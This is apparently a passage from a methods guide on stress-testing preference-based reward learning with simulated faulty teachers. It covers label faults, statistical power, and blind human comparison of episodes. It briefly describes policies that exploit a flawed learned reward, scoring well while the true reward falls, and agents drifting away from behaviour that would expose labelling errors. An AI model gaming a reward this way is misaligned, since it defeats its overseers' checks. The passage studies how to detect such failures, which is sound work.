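| As many labels reversed, all on one kind of behaviour | 1,000 | 1,000 | The effect of a shared mistake |

Each run changes one thing, so that a difference in the policy has one likely cause. The team can test combinations of faults once it knows their separate effects. It should set the strength of each fault by the share of labels altered, not by the value of the parameter that controls it. For a stochastic teacher, this means adjusting $\beta$ on a fixed set of pairs until, say, 10% of the answers are wrong. The team should test ties in two runs, discarding them in one and training on them in the other, because a tie can be more useful than a missing label.

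The last two rows of the table matter most for safety. More data will correct scattered errors, but it only reinforces systematic ones, such as a wrong label on every clip in which the gripper hides the object. Other systematic faults worth testing in a teacher are judging only the end of each clip, preferring whichever clip is sharper, and scoring every unreadable frame as harmless.

A team should run the test with live queries as well as on a fixed dataset, because in live training a bad label also affects which clips come next. Those clips can help correct the error, or the agent can move away from the behaviour that would have revealed it. The team should record the share of skips, ties and wrong labels in every session, since all three can change as the agent improves.

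Ten runs per setting may be too few. In the tests in *CLARIFY*, one method's success rate had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across runs. If two settings both vary this much, the difference between their ten-run averages has a standard error of 11 points. Halving that error takes about 40 runs per setting. The published results should show every run, or at least the average and the worst run.

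Scores alone can miss a policy that behaves strangely but happens to score well. Lee and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true reward over the trained policy's behaviour and found that the two rose and fell together reasonably well, but they did this only for the perfect teacher. The same plot for each faulty teacher would show where the learned reward rises while the true reward falls, and the team should watch those moments on video. The team should also look at the behaviours with the highest learned reward and those on which the reward models disagree most.

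The final check needs human annotators, because a simulated teacher makes only the mistakes it was programmed to make. Annotators can compare whole episodes from the policies trained on clean and faulty labels, in random order and without knowing which policy produced each episode. They should not be the people who supplied the training labels, who may miss the same things again, and they should see a second camera angle where the first could hide something. They should also say whether each episode is acceptable, since the better of two policies may still be unsafe. With 100 comparisons, a 60% preference for one policy has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a test of this size can confirm a large difference but not a small one.
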